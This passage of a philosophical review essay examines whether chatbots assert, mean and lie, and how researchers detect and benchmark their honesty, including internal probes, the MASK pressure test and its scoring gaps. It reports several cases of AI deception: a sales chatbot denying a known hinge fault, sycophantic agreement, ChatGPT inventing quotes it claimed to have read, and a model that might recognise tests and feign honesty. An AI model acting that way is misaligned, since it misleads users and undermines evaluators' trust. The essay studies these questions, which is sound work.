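Most people also don't think of chatbots as creatures much like us. Cappelen and Dever cite a survey by Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) in which only 10.5% of American adults thought that ChatGPT was sentient. Cappelen and Dever deliberately set consciousness aside, which is harder to do if Butlin and Viebahn are right that an asserter needs something to lose, and that having something to lose probably requires being conscious or caring about something.

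### Hallucination and aiming at truth

When a chatbot makes things up, it might seem that it isn't answering the question. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and it named Dave Yeates, who supposedly walked across the seabed in 1975 in about five hours. When they then asked whether anyone could cross on foot, the reply was no.

Cappelen and Dever reply that eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and invent things, and nobody concludes that children that age have no beliefs. They also warn critics against relying on error rates. An early GPT model solved about 1% of a set of simple block-stacking puzzles, compared with 78% for humans, but an argument based on such numbers may fail when the next model is released. They suggest that the Channel answer may have arisen because the question assumed that somebody had made the crossing,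 and a system with a strong compulsion to do what people ask might invent a record rather than reject the question. This explanation is coherent, but it relies on the kind of mental state that is in dispute.

Cappelen and Dever quote Emma Borg, whose objection doesn't depend on how often chatbots are wrong. She thinks chatbot outputs are meaningful but not assertions, because the norm for them is plausibility, not truth. Cappelen and Dever reply by pointing back to human irrationality. This misses the point, because careless human speakers are still subject to a norm of truth that they fail to meet.

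Cappelen and Dever's account of how a chatbot gets its aims is a better reply. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier creatures with hearts survive. Training likewise preserves the network settings that score well, and the training text comes from people who, Cappelen and Dever assume, were trying to say true things. They infer that ChatGPT aims at truth. But initial training rewards a model for predicting the text, including errors and fiction, so this history supports Borg's diagnosis at least as well. The later fine-tuning for correctness that Butlin and Viebahn discuss would give Cappelen and Dever a stronger case.

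### Whether the second book answers Williams and Bayne

*Going Whole Hog* doesn't supply the revised theory of assertion that Williams and Bayne asked for, and its method implies that nobody needs one. If a critic says that asserters must have something to lose, Cappelen and Dever can deny this, or they can conclude that ChatGPT, since it asserts, must have something to lose. The second reply is legitimate if we have better evidence that chatbots assert than that they have no interests.

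A calculator gives the answer to a sum, in one sense, and nobody infers that it has intentions. If users observe chatbots giving answers only in this sense, it doesn't follow that chatbots perform speech acts. If the claim is instead that users observe chatbots performing speech acts, it assumes what Williams and Bayne question. The book therefore mostly avoids their reply. It does shift some of the burden to Williams and Bayne, who also treat chatbots' behaviour as a reason to take assertion seriously and so need to explain why it supports only a partial version.

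### Whether the output means anything

Cappelen and Dever think ChatGPT's sentence about Paris is obviously about Paris. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that an utterance has a literal meaning only if its speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have none of them.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees a flying mammal, while everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners took it to mean the equipment. Intentions also settle whom "she" refers to, or whether "tall" means tall for a five-year-old. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words. Words have meanings only by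 convention, and they think a speaker's intention decides which conventions apply. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain. On their view, without intentions, a model's words have no meaning, although people can still gain knowledge from them.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever deny that chatbots lack the intentions, but Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be in ChatGPT's case. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires intentions, even in humans.

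Their evidence comes from human mistakes. A doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He intends Mary to get it at six o'clock, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Similarly, someone who says "tennis bat" by a slip of the tongue when she intends "tennis racket" has still produced the word "bat".

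According to Stone and Stojnić, which word a speaker has used depends on the entry her mental vocabulary selected and on that entry's history. The sporting "racket" goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a loud noise began separately in Middle English. Training pushes a language model to represent "racket" differently when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby. On this account, a model could produce one of the two words and not the other without intending anything.

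Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a person who makes a slip still intends to speak English, whereas a chatbot doesn't intend even that. But this answer works only if nothing except an intention can connect an utterance to a community's conventions. Training on British English also seems able to connect a model's use of "boot" to British conventions.

Stone and Stojnić's view also makes better sense of people's complaints about chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who calls these claims false assumes the sentences have their usual meanings.

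### Learning about the world from text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that models trained only on text have no information about the things that words refer to. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) takes this problem seriously but thinks there may be a way round it. He starts from a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, well enough to take over one side of the conversation. But it has no experience of coconuts, so it seems unable to represent them.

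Williams asks whether structure could make up for this lack of contact. Distances between marks on a map preserve the pattern of distances between real places, and researchers have found comparable patterns inside language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared a standard scheme for arranging colours with the activity that colour words produced in three models, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) could work out the dates of events from a model's activity, which changed steadily along certain dimensions from earlier events to later ones.

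Williams argues that a match is not enough, because almost any structure matches something. The system must also use the match in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. The rat may use this network to find the shortest route to a goal.

Williams says that two more deflationary explanations remain for language models. The match might be a coincidence, or the model might be tracking patterns in text that happen to resemble the world, in which case the text patterns explain its behaviour.

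If Williams's conditions are right, researchers could test for coincidence by altering a model's internal "map" and checking whether its answers about places change to fit. The explanation from text is harder to rule out, because a model whose task is to continue text may need only the patterns in the text. A model trained to be accurate about places would be a better test case.

Williams concludes only that text-trained models might represent the world. If they do, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong about what information the models have, but may still be right that the models don't intend to refer to anything. Williams also differs from Cappelen and Dever, who say their conclusions don't depend on how ChatGPT works inside.

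### Meaning without assertion

A chatbot may not be asserting anything even if its output is meaningful and its internal states represent the world. Someone who says "If the last train has gone, I'll take a taxi" hasn't claimed that the last train has gone, though those words have their usual meaning. So Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot means anything by its sentences or performs speech acts with them.

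If Stone and Stojnić are right, the passenger who missed his train because a chatbot gave the time as 23:40 can call the chatbot's sentence false without first deciding whether the chatbot has a mind. He needs a further argument to accuse it of making a false assertion, and a stronger one to call it a liar.

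## Whether chatbots can lie and how their honesty is tested

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain that philosophers usually call someone a liar only if they assert something to someone without believing it. A deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief, and may do so without lying, like a footballer who feints left and runs right. Jokes, stories, role-play and mistakes can involve false sentences without being lies, and misleading someone by accident isn't deception.

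Lying requires beliefs and the ability to assert, and deception requires intentions. Williams and colleagues say it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have any of these, though Cappelen and Dever would say ChatGPT has all of them. If Williams and Bayne are right that chatbots only partly assert, it seems to follow that chatbots can at most partly lie, but this is an inference from their view.

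### Defining deception by its effects

One way to avoid this controversy is to define deception without mentioning the deceiver's mind. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts an AI system's statement as deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the relevant information and had enough time to think. The definition covers some true statements, such as a stream of accurate reports about crimes by one group that leaves viewers with a false idea of how often its members offend.

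Tarsney argues that a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Williams and colleagues, by contrast, are concerned with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. Researchers in this field hope to detect deception that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. If deception were defined only by its effects on users, the model's internal states would not help to define it. This gives those researchers a good reason to keep the richer definition, but it doesn't show that any model satisfies it.

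The two positions are compatible. Tarsney allows that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. Someone who has already bought a faulty product may care only about the effect, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what it will do in untested situations.

Definitions based on effects also have trouble with mistakes. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann imagines a model that has learned from internet forums, falsely, that a seahorse emoji exists. The model tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post, which convinces her. On Tarsney's definition, the answer is deceptive even though it matches the model's own representation of the facts. Thormann acknowledges that the definition was meant for deceptive statements, not for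 strategic deceivers.

Dung (2025) requires a little more in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*. On his account, a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. According to Thormann, Dung counts a system as having goals whenever describing it that way helps explain and predict its behavior. Dung compares deceptive systems along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness.

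Such comparisons are useful because deception can be very simple. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes the instinctive behavior of an opossum that plays dead when threatened from the sophisticated social deception of some primates and crows. Thormann suggests that a chatbot's flattery may resemble the opossum's behavior. If contradicting users led to poor ratings in training, the chatbot may agree with everyone without aiming to make anyone believe anything.

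### Looking for beliefs and intentions

To detect a lie from a model's internal activity, researchers need to find something like a belief there and compare it with the model's answer. Williams and colleagues trace this search back to 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity that many true and false statements produce in a model. The trained probe can often classify a new statement correctly as true or false. Burns and colleagues got similar results with another method.

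The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly to new material. They also argued that information inside a system is not a belief unless the system uses it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, for example, but the tree doesn't use that information. Marks and Tegmark responded with new sets of statements and with the interventions described earlier, which tested whether models use this information.

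Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for belief-like representations. According to Thormann, the representations should be accurate where the model is competent, cohere with one another, take a similar form across topics, and affect what the model writes. A representation can meet each requirement to different degrees, which fits Williams and Bayne's view that belief has borderline cases.

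Intentions have received less attention. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams compares two kinds of internal representation with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. Thormann lists these as directive function, commitment, planning, distality and abstraction. Roughly, if a woman intends to visit her sister in June, her intention moves her to go, she won't lightly reconsider it, and it leads her to make further plans, such as booking a train. It also concerns something months away and leaves many details open. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, some of the models' representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

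Even a clear case of intention might not be enough for deception, since a model could intend to finish a rhyme without intending anything about its reader's beliefs. Thormann makes a similar point with a thermostat. He attributes "generalized" beliefs and desires to it, in a deliberately thin sense, because it registers one temperature and works towards another. But it can't deceive strategically, since nothing in it tracks what anyone else believes.

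Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the mechanism behind lying. They told a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to lie about the capital of Australia, and examined which answers its intermediate layers favoured. The false answers "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared while the model was still processing the formatting markers just before its reply. The researchers then switched off the 12 most important for lying of the model's 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text. This reduced false answers to roughly the rate of the model's ordinary errors.

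However, someone who tells a model to lie won't believe its answer, so these false answers are closer to moves in a game than to lies. Huan and colleagues also tested a simulated salesperson whose instructions gave it a reason to mislead customers. Misleading a customer is closer to ordinary lying, because the customer hasn't asked for a falsehood. The researchers improved the trade-off between honesty and sales by adjusting the model's internal activity.

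Researchers disagree about how much such work can reveal. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* warns that much better knowledge of a model's algorithms might still not reveal whether it is strategically deceiving someone. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that the search for beliefs and intentions inside models is too fragile and should be grounded in behaviour. But Thormann notes that a skilled deceiver can behave just like an honest speaker, so behaviour may not be enough either. Williams and colleagues recommend using both internal and behavioural evidence.

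Asking the chatbot whether it lied doesn't avoid the problem. If it correctly confesses, it might have inspected its own states, or it might have inferred what a system like it would probably do. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic that altered a model's internal states to test whether it would detect the change. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that the results show that the model detected a change, but not that it had direct access to what the change was about.

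### Testing a chatbot under pressure

Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety developed MASK, an honesty test that doesn't require researchers to look inside a model. It measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Consistent answers to neutral questions count as evidence of a belief.

Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to sell a folding bicycle called the Alder. The chatbot's training data included news reports that the Alder's hinge sometimes cracks. The test would work as follows:

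1. Researchers ask neutrally, three separate times, whether Alder hinges have cracked. The chatbot says yes each time.
2. They ask two related questions, such as whether the maker has recalled the bicycle because of its hinge. If these answers fit the first ones, the researchers conclude that the chatbot believes the hinges have cracked.
3. They instruct the chatbot to sell as many Alders as it can, and a customer asks about the hinge. The chatbot replies that no Alder hinge has ever cracked.
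4. Another language model works out what each answer implies about the hinges. Because the answers conflict, the researchers record a lie.

If the chatbot had missed the news reports and denied the fault in both settings, it would have made a plain factual error. Its answer would count as honest under MASK because it matches the chatbot's belief, but it would still be untruthful. The table applies three definitions to the Alder case and some variations. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

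| What the chatbot does | MASK | Tarsney's definition | Usual definition of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the fault when asked neutrally, but denies it to the customer | Lie | Deceptive | Lie, if the chatbot can believe and assert |
| Denies the fault in both settings | Honest | Deceptive | Not a lie |
| Admits the fault neutrally, but talks about the paintwork when the customer asks | Evasion | Deceptive if it falsely reassures the customer | Not a lie |
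| Gives inconsistent neutral answers, then denies the fault to the customer | No clear belief, so not a lie | Deceptive | Possibly a lie |

The last row shows a gap in the test. A salesman who assures you that the hinges don't crack, when he has no idea whether they do, is lying on the usual definition, because he asserts something he doesn't believe. MASK detects only statements that conflict with a settled belief, so a chatbot that has no settled belief and says whatever is convenient may score better than one that has clear beliefs and sometimes denies them.

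Scale Labs defines its published honesty score as the share of cases in which a model does not lie, so evasions and cases without a clear belief count toward the score. Such cases make up about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. If a model scored 60% and such cases made up 30% of its responses, it would have stated its belief in only 30% of cases.

On the 500 private examples behind the leaderboard, GPT-4o scored about 60%, Mistral Medium 3 about 43% and Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning, about 95%. Among Anthropic's later models, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, calls the test nearly saturated, meaning it leaves little room to distinguish the best models. The post also warns that a sufficiently capable model could recognise that the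 scenarios are fictional and pretend to be honest.

Some of the examples aren't clearly about lying. About a fifth are requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and another 12% are requests for disinformation. A user who asks for a false press release and gets one may go on to deceive other people with it, but the model hasn't deceived the user. Refusing might be the right response, but a model that complies has a different fault from the Alder chatbot, whose customer wanted to know whether the bicycle was safe.

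A defender of the role-play view might say that only the salesperson character lies, not the model. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) complain that researchers apply such views inconsistently and that the views' predictions are unclear. Role-play is also a poor excuse when the other person doesn't know about it. An actor who stays in character while selling you a dangerous bicycle has still deceived you. Whatever we conclude about the chatbot, a shop that knew of the fault and told its chatbot to deny it would be trying to deceive its customers.

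### Moore's paradox

A lie works because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. This also explains a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without our knowing. But asserting it would be absurd, because the speaker would present themselves as believing that it is raining and then deny believing it.

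Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise the absurdity of asserting something while denying that you believe it, known as Moore's paradox. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and added "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Overall, the models, like people, judged the "I don't believe that" sentences less sensible than the "that's okay" sentences and more sensible than the contradictions. Rewording the denial of belief generally didn't make the models more willing to accept it.

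The researchers then changed the situation so that a speaker called Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Her remark is sensible because reading a sentence aloud doesn't present it as true. The models' acceptance of it rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned step by step and by 40 when they didn't. For the ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15. The models were therefore sensitive to whether Robin was asserting something.

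A further test suggests that the models don't always reach this judgement by thinking about the speaker. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in 12 situations, and separately which situations could explain her saying Moore's sentence. In one, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it. Most models predicted that she would call it unsafe, which follows the rule that people should assert only what they believe. Yet many of the same models judged that her situation could explain her saying Moore's sentence, which would break that rule.

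When they reasoned step by step, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations that their own earlier answers had ruled out, depending on the model family. Without this reasoning, they accepted 2% to 34%. Models in two of the four families also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly apply a remembered rule about such sentences.

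These results, especially the worksheet test, give limited support to Williams and Bayne's suggestion that chatbots implicitly encode the norms of assertion. A chatbot that applies a remembered rule could still partly grasp the norm, like a student who knows a rule of grammar but can't explain it. The tests covered mostly open models and only one from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5, so larger models might do better.

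The study can't show whether a model is sincere, because every question was about Robin. A fraudster may understand that asserting something presents him as believing it, and he relies on this when he lies. A chatbot could likewise get every question about Robin right and still deny the fault in the Alder's hinge.

### The rules that developers set

Developers also need to distinguish lies from other false sentences when they write rules for their models. The honesty norms in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, apply to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a role that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. This matches the usual definition and would exclude some of the drafts and press releases in MASK. The exception wouldn't cover the Alder chatbot, because the customer didn't set up the role and was asking a sincere question.

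Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed honesty and transparency as one of five values and faithfulness to human intent as another. These two values conflict in the Alder case if only the shop's intent counts, but the customer also has an intent, which is to find out whether the hinge cracks.

Rules about honesty don't have to forbid all concealment. Williams and colleagues imagine researchers finding three mechanisms inside a model. The first hides dangerous abilities from regulators, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from people with severe chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Only the first clearly needs removing. A chatbot that openly refuses to give an address doesn't deceive anyone, because it leaves the user with no false belief.

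A model doesn't need to be a full asserter for such rules to be useful. Parents tell small children not to fib long before the children meet every philosophical condition for assertion, and the instruction gradually has some effect. For a rule against lying to work, a chatbot needs something that functions as a belief, so that developers can tell a lie from a mistake, and some sensitivity to the difference between answering a question and playing a role. A rule against misleading people in Tarsney's sense requires even less, because developers can check it by studying users. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that asserters must have something to lose, a chatbot could follow all of these rules without being a speaker that users can hold accountable for what it says.
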